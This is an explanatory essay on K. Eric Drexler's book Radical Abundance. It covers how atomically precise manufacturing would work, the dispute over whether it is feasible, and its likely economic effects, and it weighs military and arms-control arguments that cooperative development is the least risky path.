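# Drexler's Radical Abundance on managing the transition to advanced nanotechnology

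## The book and the technology it describes

*Radical Abundance: How a Revolution in Nanotechnology Will Change Civilization* (2013) is a book by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler about atomically precise manufacturing, or APM. APM is a proposed technology in which nanoscale machines would guide reactive molecules into place to build large products to an exact atomic design. (A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, the width of a few atoms.) Most of the book covers the science and engineering. In the last part, Drexler assumes the technology works, considers how it would affect economies and the military balance, and argues that states should prepare for it together.

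### From *Engines of Creation* to *Radical Abundance*

Drexler first proposed in 1981 that machinery could build complex objects by holding molecules in position while they react. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) brought the idea to general readers and centred on tiny devices he named "assemblers". Rudy Baum, in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003), recalled that the book promised pollution-free manufacture of anything, near-immortality, and the colonisation of the solar system. In a chapter of the same book titled "Engines of Destruction", Drexler warned that self-replicating assemblers and thinking machines could endanger humanity and all other life.

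*Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis at MIT, is much more cautious than *Engines*. Drexler explained the difference in an interview with Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, which published its notes as *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015). *Engines* explored the limits of what people could eventually make with machines built by earlier machines. *Nanosystems* covered fewer materials and products and aimed for a higher standard of proof. Critics have often attacked one book with arguments that apply only to the other. *Radical Abundance* is again written for general readers, but it keeps the factories described in *Nanosystems*. A review at Fourmilab calls this "a fundamental reset" of the 1986 vision.

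*Radical Abundance* also drops "nanotechnology", the word that made Drexler famous, in favour of "atomically precise manufacturing" (APM). In *From Nanotech to Zettatech* (2003), a paper for a Royal Society working group, Drexler recalled that a Japanese author had used "nanotechnology" in the early 1970s for precision glass polishing, among other things. The word caught on after *Engines*, and researchers then applied it to all kinds of unrelated work. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative uses it for the study and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres, according to Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a survey of the field. That covers carbon nanotubes and scanning microscopes, which have little to do with factories. Drexler had switched to "molecular manufacturing" by 2003 and to APM a decade later because "nanotechnology" was, as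 he told the University of Groningen (2013), "too broad and flexible". The book's two-part definition of APM, quoted in Patrick McCray's *The Once & Future Nano King* (2013), is "manufacturing using machinery based on nanoscale devices" and "products built with atomic precision".

Drexler's argument about managing the transition is in Part 6, "Bending the Arc of the Future" (pages 223 to 288 in the Barnes & Noble contents list). Chapter 15, "Transforming the Material Basis of Civilization", covers how cheap, clean production would change the physical world. Chapter 16, "Managing a Catastrophic Success", covers the economic shock. Drexler uses "catastrophic success" to mean harm that follows because a technology works and spreads fast. Chapter 17, "Security for an Unconventional Future", covers military issues. The last chapter, "Changing Our Conversation about the Future", is about getting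 people to discuss these changes before they happen.

### How a nanofactory would work

Drexler described a nanofactory to Open Philanthropy as a programmable machine, desktop-sized or larger, that turns simple chemicals into finished goods. These chemicals are small molecules made of common elements such as carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Inside the machine, nanoscale devices bind the molecules, and conveyors carry them to where they will react.

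A nanofactory would depend on controlling where molecules react. In ordinary solution chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and bond wherever they collide in the right way, so chemists have to design them to react only at the intended spot. In a nanofactory, a mechanism would bring a reactive molecule to one chosen site on the workpiece and keep it away from the others, which would rule out most unwanted reactions. Drexler calls this mechanosynthesis. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, describes it as taking place in a vacuum. Atoms would travel as parts of molecules and stay bonded to their neighbours throughout, rather than being picked up individually.

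The reactions yield small blocks. Larger devices join the blocks into components, still larger devices join the components, and the sequence ends in a product such as a computer or a solar panel. A data file specifies the product, as in 3D printing. Each of the smallest mechanisms would handle only one kind of input, for speed and efficiency, and the factory would be versatile because it contained many different mechanisms.

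Cells already do something similar. In *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* (2013), Drexler points to the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins by positioning activated building blocks one at a time in the order specified by a strand of RNA. But ribosomes work in water and make only chains of amino acids, while a nanofactory would have to make hard, dry solids such as diamond and silicon.

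Since nobody can build such machinery directly, Drexler proposes to develop it in stages. The first machines would be "3D printers" made of biological molecules and working in solution. Light would control tiny stepper motors that move a head about a nanometre at a time. The head would uncover a chosen site on a surface, and a building block drifting in the liquid would attach there. Each generation of machines would help make a stiffer and more precise one. The liquid would be removed last, because it transports molecules without extra machinery.

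### How fast it could copy itself

Drexler gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of how long a nanofactory would take to make the parts for another nanofactory. If molecular parts sit 1 nanometre apart on a conveyor moving at 10 centimetres a second, a device at the end of the line could carry out 100 million reactions a second. A real factory also needs long chains of such devices and larger machinery to put the blocks together, so Drexler cut the rate by a factor of 100, to 1 million operations a second. At that rate, a metre-scale factory could make enough parts for a second one in about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes.

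A rough calculation shows why the time is so short. In 1,000 seconds each device performs a billion operations. A solid cube of diamond 100 nanometres on a side, about the size of these mechanisms, holds about 180 million atoms. A device that adds just one atom per operation would handle several times its own mass in that time, leaving a surplus for frames, conveyors and other parts.

If every copy then started copying, the number of factories would double every 1,000 seconds. One factory would become 1,024 after ten doublings, in under three hours, and more than a million after twenty, in under six hours. However, the 1,000 seconds cover only the making of parts. Drexler is more cautious in *Nanosystems*, where, according to Open Philanthropy's survey, he puts the doubling time for production equipment at under 10,000 seconds. At 10,000 seconds, ten doublings would take about 28 hours.

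Drexler attached a severe condition to the estimate, "given adequate energy inputs and cooling". He guessed that extracting and processing raw materials might take five or ten times the thermodynamic minimum. Separating aluminium from its oxide takes at least 30 megajoules per kilogram. At five times that minimum, copying a 100-kilogram factory made of materials as hard to separate would take 15 gigajoules, and making the copy in 1,000 seconds would draw 15 megawatts. In the tenth doubling, 512 factories building copies would together draw nearly 8 gigawatts, the output of seven or eight large nuclear reactors. Most of that would become heat that had to be removed. The thousand factories would also have consumed 100 tonnes of feedstock, and a million would need 100,000 tonnes. Copying could thus continue at this speed for a matter of hours before limits on power supply, cooling and deliveries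 slowed it, though that would still be far faster than any industry has ever expanded.

### Grey goo

Fast copying brings to mind "grey goo", the scenario in which tiny self-replicating machines escape, outcompete living things and consume the Earth's resources. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that this "has nothing to do with factory-style machinery". A nanofactory cannot forage. It needs prepared feedstock, power, cooling and a file of instructions, and it makes another factory only when somebody tells it to, probably in separate pieces that need assembly. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued for desktop factories over microscopic replicators in a 2004 paper, which the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* cites.

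The argument rules out only accidental goo. Drexler and Phoenix both hold that runaway replicators are physically possible in principle, but that somebody would have to design them on purpose. They think other dangers are more likely and would arrive much sooner. Open Philanthropy accepted this order of priority in its survey but remained "highly uncertain" whether anyone could make goo at all. Drexler therefore sees the danger in what people choose to make, above all weapons, and in what happens to everyone whose living depends on the old ways of making things.

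### The dispute over feasibility

All of this assumes that nanofactories are possible. Drexler thinks they are, based on a method he calls exploratory engineering, which uses only known physics to set a lower bound on what machines that cannot yet be built could do. The method favours designs that are easy to analyse over designs that are easy to make. Drexler acknowledges in the *Physical basis* article that stiff structures like diamond are the easiest to model reliably but will be among the hardest to synthesise. His favourite precedent, in the Guardian article *Big nanotech: towards post-industrial manufacturing* (2013), is spaceflight. In the mid-20th century, engineers could already show on paper that liquid-fuelled rockets would reach the moon.

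The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-like carbon molecules. In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley argued that a machine controlling a reaction atom by atom would need many fingers, that the fingers would be too fat to fit in the space, and that atoms would stick to them. He and Drexler then exchanged four letters, which Baum introduced in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Drexler replied that the proposed machines, like enzymes and ribosomes, neither had nor needed such fingers. Smalley objected that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot make silicon, steel or most of what modern technology needs. Drexler answered that his factories contained no enzymes, and that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond by reactions that machinery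 could guide.

Smalley made a better point in the last letter, arguing that pushing two molecules together will usually produce a reaction, but mostly the wrong one, and that Drexler had never shown that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions work reliably under mechanical control. Smalley also accused Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children" with self-replicating nanobots, which Drexler had just disowned in his letters.

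Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. Smalley also overstated his case about water, since industry does a great deal of chemistry without it. Drexler later wrote to the magazine that no scientist had been willing to endorse Smalley's claim about water; the letter appears in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. The short list remains unsettled, because only experiments can show how long it is. Even the optimistic study *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, which finds the rest of the machine within reach of present-day engineering, makes an exception for the chemical fabrication of the components.

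The US National Academies reached a similar conclusion in *A Matter of Size* (2006), a National Research Council review that Congress had requested. The committee noted that Drexler's arguments "make use of accepted scientific knowledge" and identified no specific mistake in them. But a factory for large objects would have to combine very low error rates, very high speed and near-perfect efficiency, and the committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well real systems would do on any of these. It recommended funding experiments that could connect the theory to the laboratory. In the Guardian, Drexler wrote that the Academy had "called for pursuing its development", which is stronger than anything in the committee's conclusions. The committee compared this kind of work both to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket, which proved correct, and to studies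 of the space elevator, which nobody has built.

Reviewers of *Radical Abundance* split along similar lines. Baum, who had introduced the 2003 letters, reviewed it for Chemical & Engineering News under the heading "Delusions of Grandeur" and found it impractical and full of "magical thinking". Barbara Kiser in *Nature* praised the explanations and noted the large technical and political obstacles. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson thought little in *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong, but criticized the new book where it went beyond physical science. As his view shows, someone can accept the engineering and still reject Part 6, and it is also possible to accept Part 6 while rejecting the engineering, because Part 6 argues about what follows if the machines work.

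### Where the technology stands

In January 2015 Drexler did not expect nanofactories within ten years, though he thought a well-organised effort might build them in that time. As of 2026, nobody has built one.

The soft route, through biological molecules, has gained most from AI. It requires people to design molecules that fold into a chosen shape. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer, and the other half went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AI that predicts how proteins fold. In a keynote at a US Department of Energy workshop, Drexler (2015) listed what a first molecular assembly machine would need: a varied set of compatible building blocks, a mechanical system that selects where each one binds, few errors, and a reasonable time per cycle. Protein design helps most directly with the building blocks.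 The other requirements are systems engineering problems that a better folding program does not solve.

The hard route places atoms directly. The National Research Council described how, by 2004, researchers could coat silicon with a single layer of hydrogen, remove chosen hydrogen atoms with the tip of a scanning microscope, and set single phosphorus atoms into the crystal at selected sites. The method is atomically precise, but it is fast enough only for experimental devices, not for laptops. The council's committee calculated that chip-making would reach the atomic scale in the mid-2040s if its smallest features kept halving about every five years, but it warned that the trend might not hold.

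Drexler's plan depends on the soft route leading to hard machinery. The physicist Richard Jones, one of his most careful critics, also favours the soft route, but he told Open Philanthropy that he could not see how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, though he could not rule it out on technical grounds.

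## The economic case: collapsing supply chains and demand

Chapters 15 and 16 of *Radical Abundance* consider what would happen to economies if nanofactories worked and spread. Compact machines that could make almost anything, mostly from common elements, would replace long chains of specialised suppliers. Demand for raw materials, labour and conventional goods would then fall, reducing jobs, trade and the income of exporting countries even as goods became cheap.

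### Shorter supply chains and common materials

A car today contains thousands of parts from specialised plants in many countries, and those plants depend on others for metals, chemicals and machine tools. Drexler writes that small, versatile machinery "can collapse globe-spanning industrial supply chains to just a few links". In Fourmilab's account of the book, a garage-sized factory could make cars, small aircraft, computers or furniture, much as a printer can print any document. The supply chain would then consist of feedstock, energy, a design file and the factory itself. Since the factory could be near its customers, goods would also need less long-distance shipping.

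Drexler and Dennis Pamlin, who works on low-carbon policy, argue in *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* (2013) that scarce materials would lose their importance because a few common elements could replace rarer ones in most industrial uses. Carbon fibre and tough ceramics could replace structural metals. Motors could do without rare-earth magnets, because electrostatic forces work better than magnetic ones in very small machines. Where a rare element has no substitute, factories could use far less of it. They calculate that one gram of platinum, in a nanoscale catalyst running at a million cycles a second, could yield about 10 million tons of product a year. They expect more difficulty with superconductors, semiconductors and other materials that depend on special electronic properties.

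Peter McCluskey, an investor who reviewed the book on his blog in June 2013, liked the point about rare elements, particularly for solar power, but found too little detail to judge how confident to be about it. Drexler and Pamlin supply some of that detail by describing a solar cell that would absorb light with iron sulphide (pyrite) and conduct electricity through carbon. But they put this cell at the lowest of four levels of development, "physical principles known", so their description does not resolve McCluskey's doubt.

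### Cheaper goods and fewer jobs

Drexler and Pamlin also estimate how each cost of production would change. The table applies their ratios to a product that costs 100 dollars to make today. The split of the 100 dollars among these costs is assumed for illustration.

| Input | Cost today ($) | Drexler and Pamlin's ratio | Cost with nanofactories ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 60 | under 1/100 | 0.60 |
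| Materials | 20 | under 1/10 | 2.00 |
| Machinery | 10 | under 1/100 | 0.10 |
| Land | 5 | under 1/100 | 0.05 |
| Energy | 5 | about 1 | 5.00 |
| Total | 100 | | 7.75 |

The product would cost about a thirteenth as much, and energy would make up nearly two-thirds of that cost. Machinery would be cheap because nanofactories could make more nanofactories. The ratios cover only the cost of making each additional copy, not the cost of designing the product.

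Cheaper goods sell in larger numbers, which could save some jobs. Foresight Institute's *Limits and Downsides*, a chapter from an earlier book that Drexler co-wrote, therefore brings up price elasticity, the strength of this response. But labour per product would fall more than a hundredfold, so factory employment would hold steady only if people bought more than a hundred times as many products. At the prices in the table, that would mean spending nearly eight times as much on goods as they do now.

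According to the same chapter, people will go on teaching, entertaining, managing complexity and customising things for one another. In *Radical Abundance*, Drexler adds that in APM-based production, as in information technology, "the crucial labor consists of creative work". Robin Hanson disagrees in *My Critique Of Drexler*, arguing that even in information technology most jobs require knowledge and experience but little creativity.

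The economist David Autor argues in *Paradox of Abundance* that most people's main source of income is their labour, which earns money because it is scarce. If cheap machines replace it, society becomes richer, but people who own no machines may struggle to make a living. A nanofactory in every home would help, because households that make their own goods need less income, but they would still have to pay for land and other people's services. Umbrello and Baum (2018) warn in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* that licence fees or legal restrictions could reserve the benefits for one class, and that APM could cause especially acute technological unemployment because it would affect so many industries at once.

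Exporting countries face a similar problem. Drexler and Pamlin count lower demand for oil, copper, nickel and cobalt as a gain because states would have less reason to compete for them, but countries that live by selling them would lose income. Countries that rely on low wages to export manufactured goods would also lose their advantage once labour made up less than a tenth of the cost. In the book, Drexler answers that imports and trade balances would no longer be "essential to material well-being". That holds for a country with its own nanofactories, but an exporter would lose its income when its customers got nanofactories, which could be years before it had its own.

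### Why success could be catastrophic

In the Guardian article *Big nanotech: an unexpected future* (October 2013), Drexler warned that nanofactories could make desirable products on such a scale that, "unless moderated or managed", they would collapse demand for many natural resources, for labour and for conventional products. He calls this a catastrophic success because the harm would come from people getting what they want at a low price, and better nanofactories would do more harm.

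A reader of the book, quoted in the blog post *Catastrophic Success* (2013), called this "an advanced form of creative destruction", the process by which new technologies ruin old businesses but create more opportunity than they destroy. Creative destruction usually affects a few industries at a time, and displaced workers can move to others. If mining, manufacturing and energy all shrank within a few years, those workers would have far fewer industries to move to.

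Drexler models this disruption on digital media. In the book he writes that the physical revolution, "if unconstrained, could unfold at the speed of new digital media". The reader in *Catastrophic Success* extended the comparison, imagining the music industry's troubles spreading to manufacturing, agriculture and energy.

The music industry's history partly supports this. Revenue from recorded music had risen for decades before 1999 and then fell steadily, as the economist Joel Waldfogel noted in *Copyright Research in the Digital Age* (2012). People could get more music than ever, and the companies that sold it earned less. But much of the loss came from unpaid copying, which depended on weak copyright enforcement as well as low copying costs. By contrast, readers paid for e-books, although copying one costs almost nothing. Pamlin notes in the preface to the 2013 report that the largest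 online bookseller was selling more e-books than printed books by 2011. Owners of product designs might likewise keep prices well above the cost of production, which would reduce companies' losses but not help factory workers.

The comparison also overstates the speed. Music sales took more than a decade to fall, and subscription streaming later brought revenue back. Making each car also takes energy and material, whereas copying a file takes almost none. But the comparison understates the scale of the danger, because recorded music employs a tiny part of the workforce and the production of physical goods employs a large part.

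### An example: removing carbon dioxide from the air

In his Guardian article, Drexler uses carbon capture to illustrate what such factories could do. He estimates that capturing and compressing the excess carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would take about 30 terawatt-years of energy, equal to ten years of the world's electricity production at the time (about 3 terawatts). To supply that energy within a decade, he proposes 100 billion square metres of solar panels, about 1% of the area of the Sahara.

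The panel area is large enough to supply the power. Three terawatts from 100 billion square metres is 30 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, or about 11% of the roughly 250 to 280 watts that desert sunlight provides on average. Drexler's estimate of the energy needed to capture the carbon dioxide is more optimistic. In 2013 the air held roughly 900 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide than before industrialisation, so his figure works out to about 1 megajoule per kilogram. That is a little over twice the theoretical minimum for separating the gas from air, and present-day capture plants use several times his figure. The estimate therefore assumes very efficient capture machines as well as cheap panels.

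In *Is Climate Change a Manufacturing Problem?*, Drexler (2013) wrote that a project to remove excess greenhouse gases from the atmosphere could finish within decades, where natural processes would take centuries. He thought the project too costly with the manufacturing methods of 2013 but practical with atomically precise manufacturing (APM).

The same panels would put whole industries out of business. After the cleanup, they could keep producing 3 terawatts, enough to replace every power station running in 2013. Coal mines and gas fields would lose their largest customers. Drexler also suggests using solar energy to turn carbon dioxide and water into liquid fuel, which would take much of the market from oil exporters. Even today's solar manufacturers would suffer, since nanofactories would make panels in rolls with almost no labour.

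In a talk that the Oxford Martin School reported in January 2014, Drexler warned policymakers against relying on APM to fix climate change or resource shortages, because "the time required to get from here to these technologies is unknown".

### What Drexler proposes

Drexler says much less about how to soften the shock. In the Guardian he calls for "societal agreements and regulatory regimes" that would steer APM towards solving problems and limit disruption, but he doesn't describe any. Drexler and Pamlin recommend that states develop the technology jointly and openly, partly so that they can cooperate to stabilise their economies. Neither text explains who would support displaced workers, how quickly governments should let cheap new goods into their markets, or how oil exporters should replace their lost revenue.

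Drexler's interviews suggest a reason. He told Beckstead (2014), in *A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014*, that major policy research would be premature until more people accepted that APM was feasible. A few months later he told Open Philanthropy that a future policy community could study effects on employment and which jobs people would still do. This is a sensible order for spending research money, but it fits badly with his warning that change could come fast, since governments take years to set up pensions, retraining schemes or new taxes.

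One of Drexler's safety proposals, a nanofactory restricted to a narrow range of approved products, might help. It is meant to keep people from making weapons, but a government could also use it to introduce cheap goods one industry at a time. Drexler did not propose this use to Open Philanthropy.

Some reviewers tried to fill the gap. The Space Review's *The coming era of atomically precise manufacturing and its implications for space* suggests that people in mining, retail and transport could earn a living by industrialising the Moon and settling space. It does not explain who would pay them, or why robots would not do that work too. Umbrello and Baum want any development of APM to accompany wider efforts to improve people's lives. They expect the extra wealth to bring only modest benefits, since the world will probably be richer by the time APM arrives and additional money does less for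 people who already have plenty.

### Would it happen suddenly?

Hanson accepts most of the economics, including that mature APM would shorten supply chains, reduce long-distance trade, lower demand for rare elements and bring the cost of goods close to that of energy, cooling and raw materials. He objects that Drexler knows little social science and assumes without argument that these changes will come suddenly. Hanson guessed that the world had come 10 to 30% of the way to mature APM in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with one to three centuries still to go. Over that time, the loss of factory jobs would resemble the decline of farm work, which was painful but gave most families a generation or more to adjust.

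Drexler replied that Hanson was judging progress by work labelled "nanotechnology". He said the relevant progress was in the molecular sciences, where researchers had gone from building precise structures of hundreds of atoms to structures of millions. He also said he was describing how fast progress could be, not predicting that it would be that fast. Hanson answered that the book's account of the social consequences relies throughout on the sudden scenario. He also argued that sending designs as files does not make them improve quickly, since novels and music are sent as files too and are not improving quickly.

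Hanson's argument is stronger. Mature nanofactories would probably spread fast because they can copy themselves, but that ability doesn't imply that early ones will be any good. A long period of expensive, limited machines would give economies time to adapt. McCluskey also found Drexler's case for acceleration unconvincing. He thought a better argument was that investment will surge once venture capitalists see that a few years of work can produce something to sell.

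Drexler has a better answer to Hanson's other complaint. Hanson read the book as claiming that people would feel they had "enough" and stop caring about differences in income. Drexler replied that the passage was about the vital interests of states, and that he knew people would still compete for things whose value depends on others not having them. Hanson accepted the correction about context but doubted that a state could lose interest in resources while its citizens still wanted more.

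McCluskey also raised the physical limit of waste heat, and wanted numbers to support Drexler's claim that it will "have little adverse impact". Humanity's present energy use, spread over the Earth's surface, is about 0.04 watts per square metre, while the carbon dioxide added since industrialisation traps about 2. Energy use would have to grow about fiftyfold to add as much heat. Solar power would add less heat than these figures imply, because much of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. Drexler's claim therefore holds for a world several times richer, but not for unlimited growth.

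### Poor countries

Another reviewer, trained in materials engineering, worried that APM could trap poor countries in poverty. Poor countries earn money by selling goods to rich ones, which would stop buying if they could make everything at home. Poor countries might then never earn enough to acquire nanofactories. The reviewer thought this danger would be greatest while nanofactories were still expensive and only partly effective.

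The reviewer also argued that geography would limit what nanofactories could do for the poor, citing nitrogen-deficient soils in Africa, scarce water and mountainous land. In the comments, McCluskey pointed out that the air is full of nitrogen and that bacteria already turn it into a form plants can use. He thought sufficiently advanced technology could overcome the other obstacles too. The reviewer withdrew the point and became much more confident that APM would help the places that most need it. Drexler had similarly told Open Philanthropy that people in rural Africa could feed a nanofactory with elements from local materials and the air, given a chemical processor and enough energy.

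The worry about trade still holds after that correction, but money may not be the main obstacle. Once mature nanofactories exist, a rich country could make and give one away at little cost, and the recipient could use it to make more. The reviewer expected rich countries to be generous unless they feared what the recipients might build. A restricted nanofactory that made only pumps, greenhouses and solar panels would ease that fear, but it would leave the recipient dependent on whoever decided what the nanofactory could make.

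## The military case: surprise, arms races and cooperative development

A rich country might hesitate to give nanofactories away because a machine that makes pumps could make weapons with a different data file. In chapter 17 of *Radical Abundance*, Drexler argues that APM could change the military balance faster than governments could follow, and that rival states would be safer developing it together. He told Open Philanthropy that the best source on arms control was his report with Pamlin, which compares APM with nuclear weapons in detail.

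### How a short lead could become a large one

In a passage that Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler*, Drexler notes that military competitors have typically reached new technological thresholds years apart, as with nuclear weapons, satellites, computer chips and stealth aircraft. The leader then needed more years to turn a prototype into a large force, which gave the others time to catch up. With APM, each generation of machines would help build the next, and factories could copy themselves within hours. Drexler therefore thinks a gap "measured in months or less" could produce "radical military asymmetries", even if the leader used only a small part of the technology's potential.

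The value of a lead depends on how quickly one generation follows another. If military capability doubles with each generation, the leader is stronger by a factor of 2^(lead ÷ generation length). A six-month lead therefore makes the leader about 19% stronger if generations last two years, but 64 times as strong if they last one month.

Hanson's complaint that Drexler assumes sudden change is therefore most damaging here. He points out that the ability of jet aircraft to circle the world quickly never meant the first nation with any industry could take over the world. Drexler and Pamlin make a narrower claim that is easier to defend: APM would shorten the step from final testing to large-scale production. Engineers would still have to invent and test each weapon, but a state with a proven design could have it in huge numbers before its rivals had any. In the talk reported by the Oxford Martin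 School, Drexler also warned of an arms race if APM made accurate weapons for a fraction of their present cost.

### Misjudgement and pre-emption

Drexler and Pamlin expect materials, motors, computers and production rates to improve by factors ranging from tens to millions. With little experience to guide them, military planners would overrate some new weapons, underrate others and miss some uses, and their institutions would respond slowly to what they learned. Drexler and Pamlin expect such errors "not once, but many times, in many areas".

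Under adversarial development, in which rival states work separately and in secret, these errors could start a war. A government that cannot see into a rival's laboratories has to guess, and caution pushes it to assume the worst. If it thinks the rival will be able to disarm it next year, it has a motive to attack pre-emptively. The rival can work this out and has a motive to attack even earlier. There are nuclear precedents, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons. In a 1997 paper hosted by the Foresight Institute, Mark Gubrud warned that warning and decision times would shrink.

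Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter from the same early book as *Limits and Downsides*, sketches a future in which a military threat emerges even though no great power is especially hostile. Japan builds the first molecular manipulator and keeps the method secret for commercial reasons. Europe and the United States then start their own secret projects. Planners have to consider what other powers could do, whatever those powers intend. In war games, they keep finding ways for the most advanced power to disarm the rest safely, while "defenses seem possible in principle, but not in time".

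Cheap, remotely operated weapons that disable people without killing them would add to the danger. Leaders now hesitate to use force partly because their own soldiers will die and partly because killing foreigners provokes outrage, and these weapons would weaken both restraints. They would also make it harder to tell when a war had begun. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but small machines that watch, block or restrain people could also have civilian uses.

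Drexler himself gave the best reason to doubt that APM would come as a surprise. He told Beckstead in 2014 that informed observers would probably see mature APM coming, because nanostructures would first become stiffer and mechanisms would gain more moving parts. He thought a secret project "implausible in the present climate", but few people in government believed in APM at the time. A government that came to believe in it might classify its research, which would hide the warning signs from outsiders just as they began to matter.

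### A sensor for every square metre

Drexler describes a one-gram device that could have teraflops of computing power (trillions of operations a second), a million terabytes of storage and better-than-human sensors, yet use only as much power as a mobile phone on standby. If such devices cost a dollar a kilogram, he writes, $100 billion would buy roughly one for every square metre of land in the world.

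The sum is about right. The world has 149 million square kilometres of land, or 149 trillion square metres, so one device per square metre would weigh 149 million tonnes in total and cost $149 billion. Drexler's $100 billion would buy two devices for every three square metres. The storage is physically possible, since a gram of carbon has about 6,000 atoms for each bit in a million terabytes. Power is manageable too. A phone on standby draws perhaps 20 milliwatts, which a solar film of about five square centimetres could supply on average.

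Delivery and communication would be harder. Drexler suggests small drones, but drones carrying 10 kilograms each would need 10 billion flights to spread $100 billion of devices, and that sum doesn't cover the flights. If every device sent back just one kilobyte a second, the total would be hundreds of times today's internet traffic, so the devices would have to select which data to send. The materials engineer who reviewed the book also doubted that such small machines would work well outdoors, where conditions are much less predictable than inside a factory.

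The price of a dollar per kilogram is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. A government would have little reason to watch every square metre of Siberia. Covering Greater London would take about 1,600 tonnes of devices, costing $1.6 million at Drexler's price and $160 million at a hundred times that. Many governments could afford either. Such coverage would also make pre-emption more tempting, because mobile missiles survive a first strike only if the attacker cannot find them.

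### Why nuclear arms control would not carry over

Drexler and Pamlin compare APM with nuclear weapons across 18 aspects. These six matter most for arms control.

| Aspect | Nuclear weapons | APM |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | Large and specialised | Common, laboratory-scale |
| Critical resource | Special nuclear materials | Special design information |
| Leaks | Cannot transfer physical tools or materials | Can transfer software tools and designs |
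| Assessing a rival's forces | Possible, and changes are slow | Type and quantity may both be unknown, and changes can be rapid |
| Defining what to limit | One class of devices with few uses | Extremely varied products made with general-purpose tools |
| Monitoring | Can require inspection of nuclear sites | Would require openness across many areas of research |

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and arms control relies on both being difficult to make. Inspectors can therefore measure the material at a limited number of sites and check whether any is missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for one bomb. A state that wants a secret bomb has to build a secret reactor or enrichment plant, which is hard to hide.

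APM would offer no comparable material to count, because its feedstocks would contain common elements that every chemical industry handles. Weapons counts would also go out of date quickly. At the rate Drexler estimated, a 100-kilogram nanofactory with enough power and cooling could make more than eight tonnes of parts a day, so a state that had respected a limit on drones could exceed it within a week of deciding to. Negotiators would also have trouble defining the drones, because delivery vehicles and farm machines would use the same motors, sensors and computers.

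The comparison exaggerates the difference in one respect. A design file is useless to anyone who lacks a nanofactory, and Drexler told Open Philanthropy that developing one would need a multidisciplinary engineering organisation of a kind that small laboratories in the molecular sciences do not have. Other states could notice a programme of that size from its hiring, its equipment and what its scientists stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb.

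The comparison with nuclear weapons is strongest after the first nanofactories exist, when one stolen machine and a set of files could start a programme. Drexler thought states could probably control access to finished nanofactories with policies like those for nuclear weapons, but he saw no effective way under 2015 policies to stop a country from developing its own.

### Developing the technology together

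Drexler and Pamlin consider an arms race, dominance by one state, and cooperation, and judge cooperation by far the least risky. They want the states to share laboratory research from the start. Under a checklist in their report, laboratories would host foreign researchers, help them use special equipment, and synthesise or analyse chemicals for them on request, and an open database would hold the results. Participants would also draw up technology roadmaps, as the semiconductor industry did for years when rival manufacturers and their suppliers agreed in public on what future chips would require and when.

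Their first argument is that states would have less to fight over if they needed fewer scarce materials and fuels. They quote a 2009 US Defense Department report that found China's need for metals and fossil fuels increasingly shaped its strategy, and a Chinese white paper that described intensifying struggles for strategic resources. David King, a former British government chief scientific adviser, suggested that historians might see the Iraq war as the first of the "resource wars".

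The second argument concerns monitoring. An APM treaty would require each side to understand what the other was doing across much of chemistry, biology and engineering, and occasional inspections could hardly provide that understanding. Scientists who worked in one another's laboratories would gain it on the job, and their joint research would also build confidence between governments.

### Restricted nanofactories

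Openness between governments does not address the risk from groups outside government. In the book, Drexler calls it "a vital national interest" to keep hostile groups from using APM without constraint, and he thinks this shared interest could bring states together. His technical proposal is a restricted nanofactory that makes only approved products. He told Open Philanthropy that its makers could carefully widen the range of products over time. Converting one into a machine that makes dangerous weapons would be very difficult without tools as capable as a general-purpose nanofactory, so a thief would already need capabilities close to those he hoped to gain.

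This is a better safeguard than a software lock, which somebody only has to break once. But harmless products can still strengthen an army. One reader of the book argued that an enemy with ordinary weapons and APM-built infrastructure would be more dangerous than one with APM weapons and ordinary infrastructure, because wars depend heavily on transport and supply. The materials engineer added that people could salvage efficient motors and power sources for use in weapons.

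Restricted nanofactories also do little to control the governments that build them, because somebody has to own the more capable machines that make the restricted ones. Drexler said that ensuring only safe nanofactories exist is mainly a problem for institutions.

### Would a smaller prize stop the race?

Weaker competition for resources would remove some reasons for war, but probably not the most dangerous one in Drexler's account, the fear of being disarmed. In his pre-emption scenario, a state attacks out of this fear, which it can have even if it wants nothing its rival owns. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons even though both had plenty of land, oil and metal.

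States also fight over territory, status and ideology, so conflict could continue even if Hanson is wrong that they will keep competing for resources. The materials engineer thought governments would spread their values by subtler means than conquest, since conquest would bring few resources. But cheap non-lethal weapons would also make conquest cheaper.

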